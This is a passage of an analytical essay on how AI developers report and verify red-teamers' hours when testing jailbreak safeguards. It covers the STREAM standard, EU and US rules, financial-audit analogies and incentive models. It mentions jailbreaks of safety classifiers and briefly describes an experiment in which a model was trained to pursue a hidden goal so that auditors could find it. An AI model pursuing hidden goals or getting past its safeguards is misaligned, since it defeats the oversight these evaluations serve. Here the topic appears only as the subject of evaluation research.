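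The February 2026 report followed the same approach. Anthropic had seen no publicly known universal jailbreak for its upgraded classifiers since their launch in May 2025, which fits its earlier prediction. But Anthropic had taken longer than it hoped to fix jailbreaks it learned of privately. In the safety-case model, slower fixes would raise the estimated risk. Anthropic said it was working on its response times, but it did not calculate how the delays affected the estimate.

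By August 2026 the company was giving some probabilities, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi. The company put the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts to make a novel biological or chemical weapon at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance of use after a success at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplied together, these give a range from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500, a 400-fold difference. None of the three measures how long the group would need to evade safeguards.

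Clymer and colleagues' safety case also requires the safeguards to stay in place, which has proved hard to guarantee. They support this assumption with the developer's commitments and the unlikelihood that an outsider would remove the safeguards. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Testers attacking the classifiers would not have discovered this, however many hours they spent, unless they had used the contractors' accounts.

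## What should be reported, and can anyone check it?

When a developer estimates risk from testers' hours, it has the records of those hours, but outside readers usually have only a sentence or two in a system card. Researchers and governments have drawn up rules for what such documents should contain, but a developer can follow most of these rules without letting outsiders check any of the hours.

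### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, their reporting standard, in August 2025, after 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and non-profits had commented on it. A model report can earn up to one point on each of 28 criteria, with half a point for minimal detail and a full point for all or most of the requested detail. The researchers consider a report adequate for independent scrutiny only if it earns full points on all 28.

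Several of the criteria concern people's time and qualifications.

| Subject | Minimum, for half a point | Also needed for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get past safeguards | Which safeguards were active, and whether testers tried to get past them | How rigorous the attempts were, for example in time spent |
| Experts who set a human comparison score | Their number and qualifications | How the evaluators recruited them |
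| Those experts' working conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Time spent on a typical question, and how the evaluators motivated them |
| Human graders | Qualifications and employer | Their number, and how the evaluators recruited them |
| Interpretation of results | Some statement about how long the safety team had before release | A rough figure |

A report can therefore earn half a point for its red-teaming without reporting hours. Even for full credit, hours are only one possible measure of rigour.

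The standard includes sample texts about invented AI systems as examples of good reporting. In one, an internal red team developed its attacks "over 6 weeks (240 person-hours in total)", then spent another 12 person-hours on a test where the model often refused. The 240 hours average 40 a week, which could be one person working full time or six people each working less than seven hours a week. The text doesn't give the number of testers, their skills or the longest time anyone spent. If the team had found no break in those 240 hours, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of breaks at one per 80 hours.

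Another model report is easier to interpret because it gives the time each group spent. Six full-time researchers worked for eight weeks to get the best performance out of the model, which is about 1,900 hours at 40 hours a week. Outside red-teamers added 120 person-hours, and subject experts added another 40.

The example text for a human comparison gives both the time allowed and the time used. Fifteen experts had eight hours for the test and spent an average of 7.5 minutes per question. If the test had 48 questions, as in another of the examples, they would have used about six of their eight hours, so the limit probably didn't hold most of them back. They earned $200 an hour, or $1,600 for the full eight hours, and the largest bonus for a high score was $200, which is a fairly weak incentive to struggle with a hard question. Fourteen of the 15 rated their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher,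 but such ratings are easy to exaggerate.

McCaslin and colleagues ask for the dates when testing ended, when the team discussed the results and when the model was released, because some safety teams have had only hours or days to consider results before a release. Even a thousand hours of red-teaming can have little influence if the findings arrive the night before. In the example on interpretation time, testing ended on 23 December, the team discussed the results from 1 to 15 January, and the model was released on 25 January.

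STREAM grades reporting, not the quality of the tests, so a developer could fully describe a poor test and get top marks. Version 1 covers only question sets and similar benchmarks in chemistry and biology, and STREAM warns that it is not sufficient for red-teaming or uplift trials. It counts only what appears in the model report, so a system card would get no credit if the developer explained in a separate research paper how it estimated testers' hours.

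### Advice for uplift trials

An appendix to STREAM gives preliminary advice on uplift trials, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends that researchers report how they recruited participants, what they meant by "novice", what experience participants had with AI, and what training they received. It also recommends stating which models the participants used and whether the safeguards were on.

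A company that recruits its own employees as participants may get people with more technical skill than most attackers. Colleagues may also share what they learn, which can pass AI advice to the group that isn't supposed to have it. In a shared laboratory, one person's contaminated equipment can ruin another's samples, and the second person may lose days of work that an attendance record would still count as effort.

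The interviewees wanted participants to get hourly pay and bonuses for reaching milestones, so that they would be about as motivated as a real attacker. But bonuses also give the comparison group a reason to use AI secretly. The appendix suggests installing monitoring software on participants' devices and publicly reporting any cheating. Its main suggestion on time limits is that researchers acknowledge when a study was too short.

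A few recruitment figures can tell readers a lot about who took part in a study. For their trial of an unreleased Amazon model, Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered. They checked every registrant by hand against the entry criteria and ended up with 527 usable red teams. They also tried to spread people with different amounts of AI experience evenly across the groups. The participants were therefore a small and willing minority of those invited, which might make them more persistent than the average novice.

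### What developers disclose

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025. Usually two of the researchers scored each test separately, and then all three discussed the scores. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

| Model report | Criteria at least partly met, per test | Human score on the virology test | Uncertainty range on the virology test |
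|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 | No | Yes |

Eight of the 23 criteria in the comparison were fully met by at least one report, and seven were not even partly met by any. No report gave an example question or stated what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the average report was probably worse.

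One of their examples shows how an omitted detail can mislead. OpenAI's o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question. On the harder version that the test's designers recommend, where several choices may be correct, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. A reader who saw only the first result would have concluded the newer model was no better. An unreported change in the experts' time limit could similarly distort a comparison between people and models.

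Reed and colleagues left out red-teaming and uplift trials, so their scores don't show how well developers report hours. Practice in these tests varies widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. Some exercises had no stated expertise requirement, while others used licensed professionals or security specialists. Incentives ranged from prize money to appeals to help make AI safe.

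The more recent documents discussed earlier often give totals, such as the hours people spent in Anthropic's public competition on Claude Fable 5 or the computing time OpenAI used to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. These totals measure different things, and none shows how much work each tester did.

A developer could fix much of this by adding one line to the system card that gives the number of testers who worked for more than 10, 50 and 100 hours. Readers could then distinguish many people making short attempts from a few people working for a long time, which they can't do from the total hours alone. The added line would not help an attacker.

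### What official rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, has some of the most specific official language on testers' time and qualifications. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise that their evaluation teams will combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A doctorate, recognised publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience can indicate this expertise. So can three years of relevant work, or having designed a published test that others have reviewed or widely use.

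These are generous alternatives, and they avoid making a doctorate compulsory. But a qualified team that hardly tries would still comply.

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period, for most risks and methods, to design the test, fix errors in it, run it and analyse the results. In 20 days, one full-time person would work about 160 hours, and a team of five about 800. Either level of staffing could satisfy the Code, which specifies "adequate staffing" but no number.

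Signatories also promise to use independent outside evaluators unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they searched early and couldn't find anyone suitable. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. The outside evaluators should get adequate time too. AISI spent far less than 20 business days on Claude Fable 5, although the time it reported seems to cover only the attack.

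Other guidance is more general. Staufer and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a checklist for describing the circumstances of an evaluation, including the resources available and any independent review. They found that reports particularly neglect process integrity, meaning whatever protects an audit from error or pressure. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five steps for building a case that safeguards are strong enough. Canada's ISED, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, says evaluators should disclose enough for others to judge a test's quality and limits and, where feasible, to repeat it.

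In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, published *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*. The guidance covers tests that score each answer without direct human judgement, and does not address how long a developer should employ a red team.

In the United States, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors. The White House announced the accord in September 2026 and its first deadlines in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the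 White House as saying that the standards are for the companies' "internal controls". The published commitments don't specify the auditors' hours or qualifications.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is consistent with the published text.

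The government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models, which it had kept confidential. In September 2026, a group of advocates asked the president to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework might contain detailed requirements for testers' time, but the public can't use them to judge a number in a system card while they are confidential.

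### Ways to check the work

A full report is still only the developer's account. Outsiders could check it in several ways, and some of them are already in use.

| Method | What it can confirm | What it can miss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server logs | When testers sent messages, and how many | Work away from the model, and whether the messages were serious | In use, but the developer holds the logs |
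| Statement by a third party | That an outsider saw evidence the public can't see | How carefully the outsider looked | Part of STREAM; government institutes already report on some of their own tests |
| Review of stored transcripts | Whether attempts were varied and relevant | Ideas that testers considered but never tried | Feasible, but random checks by outsiders are mostly a proposal |
| Repeat test by a second team | Whether other people find what the first team missed | Weaknesses that neither team can find | In use, though usually on different versions or with different access |
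| Planted weaknesses | Whether a team finds flaws that are known to exist | Flaws of a different kind | Tried in research on hidden goals; a proposal for safeguard tests |

Anthropic estimates bounty hours from logs. The logs are hard to dispute as a record of messages, but outsiders have to trust the company to have kept and counted them properly.

When the details are sensitive, STREAM allows the developer to give them instead to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the model report. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry association of AI developers, likewise describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims. A statement that describes a specific check, such as "We recalculated the hours of 40 testers chosen at random, and the totals were within 10 percent," would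 be much stronger evidence than one that says only "We received the logs."

Transcripts can show how testers spent the reported hours. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 messages chosen at random from a programme that reported 3,000 hours, and 30 have nothing to do with the attack. The best estimate is that 15 percent of all messages are irrelevant, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 10 to 21 percent. If irrelevant messages take as long as the others, about 2,550 hours were spent on testing.

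The EU Code makes outside evaluators' hours harder to check, because signatories promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' test runs without permission. A developer therefore can't estimate the hours from its logs unless the evaluators agree. The restriction is reasonable, because a developer could otherwise learn the evaluators' methods and prepare its next model for them. To make their hours checkable, the evaluators could keep their own transcripts and let another institute sample them.

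A second team provides a different kind of check, because it tests the result instead of the record. If both teams find some weaknesses, the overlap gives an estimate of how many there are in total. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations the same way. If the first team finds n₁ weaknesses, the second finds n₂, and m are the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂/m.

For example, if one team finds six weaknesses, the other finds five, and three are on both lists, the estimated total is 10. The teams have found eight between them, so about two remain. The estimate is too low if both teams favour the same methods, because their lists will overlap even when many other weaknesses exist. It also fails when the lists have no weaknesses in common, which is usually the case after a clean result.

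Planting known flaws can help readers interpret a red-team test that found no real ones. A developer could put ten flaws into a test copy of the system and tell the red team only that some may exist. If the team finds eight, it probably finds about 80 percent of flaws of that difficulty, although with only ten planted flaws the 95 percent confidence interval is 44 to 97 percent. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the real system has a serious flaw of similar difficulty. If the team finds only planted flaws, that chance falls to about 17 percent, but uncertainty about the team's skill alone means it could be anywhere from 2 to 36 percent.

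Testing a team on a copy of the system with planted flaws is a much better way to estimate how likely it is to find something than guessing from its hours and degrees. The main difficulty is making planted flaws as hard to find as real ones. A developer can plant only the kinds of weaknesses it has already thought of, and a team that is good at finding those may not be good at finding new ones. The flawed copy would also need strict protection, since it would be easier to misuse than the real system.

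In a related 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not. The teams were looking for misbehaviour in the model rather than weaknesses in its safeguards, but the experiment shows that it is practical to plant a flaw and see who finds it.

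### What happened when auditors counted hours

Investors who rely on a financial audit have the same difficulty as readers of a system card. A company pays an accounting firm to check its books, and outsiders see the firm's opinion but not the work behind it. Audit firms record hours much more systematically than red teams do, and researchers have studied those records for decades.

Some evidence from financial auditing suggests that hours matter. Caramanis and Lennox (2008), in *Audit Effort and Earnings Management*, studied 9,738 audits in Greece for which they had data on auditors' hours. Companies whose auditors worked fewer hours were more likely to report profits that looked inflated. The study was observational, so the companies may have differed in other ways, but it is more direct evidence than exists for red-teaming hours.

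Recorded hours are not fully reliable. Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor Time Budget Pressure*, surveyed senior auditors at large firms in Ireland and found that tight time budgets went together with unrecorded work and with shortcuts that lower audit quality. Auditors have a reason to leave hours out, because finishing within budget makes them look efficient. If a job takes 500 hours and the team records 450, the firm may budget 450 the next year, and that year's team will have the same reason to hide 50 hours.

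An AI red team could misreport its hours in either direction. A contractor on a fixed budget may record too few, as auditors do, while a bounty participant may report too many. Overstated hours make the developer look better whatever the result, because they make the search seem more thorough if nobody broke the safeguards and the safeguards seem harder to break if somebody did. Understated hours do the opposite, so a developer has less reason to check for overstated hours than for understated ones.

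In November 2024 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American regulator that oversees auditors of listed companies, tried to make some of these numbers public by adopting rules for "firm and engagement metrics". For audits of larger companies, firms would have had to publish, among other things, partners' and managers' share of the hours, staff workloads, experience, and how much of the work took place before and after the end of the company's financial year.

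The metrics would have improved on a single total by showing who did the work and how heavy their workloads were. Critics objected to the cost, especially for smaller firms, and argued that investors could misread the figures without context. The rules needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the PCAOB withdrew them in early 2025 before they took effect, so nobody knows whether investors would have found the metrics useful or whether firms would have learned to manage the figures.

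South Korea went further and introduced standard audit hours. Under a reform of its audit law that took effect in November 2018, the national accountants' institute sets these hours based on a company's size and other characteristics. If an audit's hours fall far below the standard, regulators can choose the company's next auditor. Recorded hours and fees rose after the reform.

It is hard to tell how much audits improved as a result. The same reform required many listed companies to accept an auditor chosen by the regulator after six years of choosing their own, so any improvement could be due to greater independence rather than the extra hours. Some of the extra hours may also be work that auditors had previously done without recording it, in which case the rule made the records more accurate without changing the audits much.

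A standard of this kind would be harder to set for AI. Auditors do broadly similar work every year for thousands of companies, so an institute can estimate what a typical audit needs. Red teams face new models and safeguards every few months, and their tools keep improving, so any fixed minimum would soon be out of date.

### When hours become the target

If regulators or customers reward high hour counts, testers and developers will have a reason to produce hours that are easy to count. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) shows when such rewards do more harm than good.

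In a simple version of their model, a tester divides effort between two activities. One is sending attacks, which the log records. The other is work the log misses, such as studying earlier refusals and planning a new approach. The tester does some of both without a bonus, because people usually take some interest in their work. The developer then offers a bonus for each logged hour. The best bonus is

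β = (B₁ − γB₂)/(1 + rσ²(1 − γ²)).

B₁ is the value to the developer of another hour of logged work, and B₂ is the value of another hour of unlogged work. γ, which is between 0 and 1, is how much unlogged work the tester drops for each extra logged hour. r is the tester's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of random error in the log. A noisier log ties the bonus less closely to effort, so the best bonus is smaller.

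Suppose γ is 0.6, so that a tester who logs 10 more hours does 6 fewer hours of planning. If an hour of planning is worth as much as an hour of sending attacks, a bonus for logged hours still helps, but each extra logged hour adds only 40 percent of what it seems to. If planning is worth twice as much, the numerator becomes 1 − 0.6 × 2, or −0.2, and any bonus for logged hours makes the testing worse even though the reported total goes up.

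This could easily happen in red-teaming. The hardest jailbreaks may depend on long thought between attempts, but a tester paid per logged hour has a reason to keep typing instead.

A developer can make its total hours misleading even if its testers report them honestly. With $20,000, it could hire novices at $20 an hour for 1,000 hours or specialists at $100 an hour for 200. If readers compare only totals, the novices look five times as thorough, although the specialists may be much more likely to find a serious weakness. Publishing qualifications along with the hours would help, but it would also give the developer a reason to hire people with impressive degrees, whether or not they can get past a classifier.

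Two remedies follow from Holmström and Milgrom's model. One is to pay a fixed wage when the most valuable part of a job is hard to measure, and accept that some people will do less than they could. The other is to give measurable and unmeasurable work to different people. A developer could pay bounty hunters for working jailbreaks, which it can verify, and have a separate salaried team study the failed attempts and write up what nobody has tried yet. Neither group would earn more by logging more hours.
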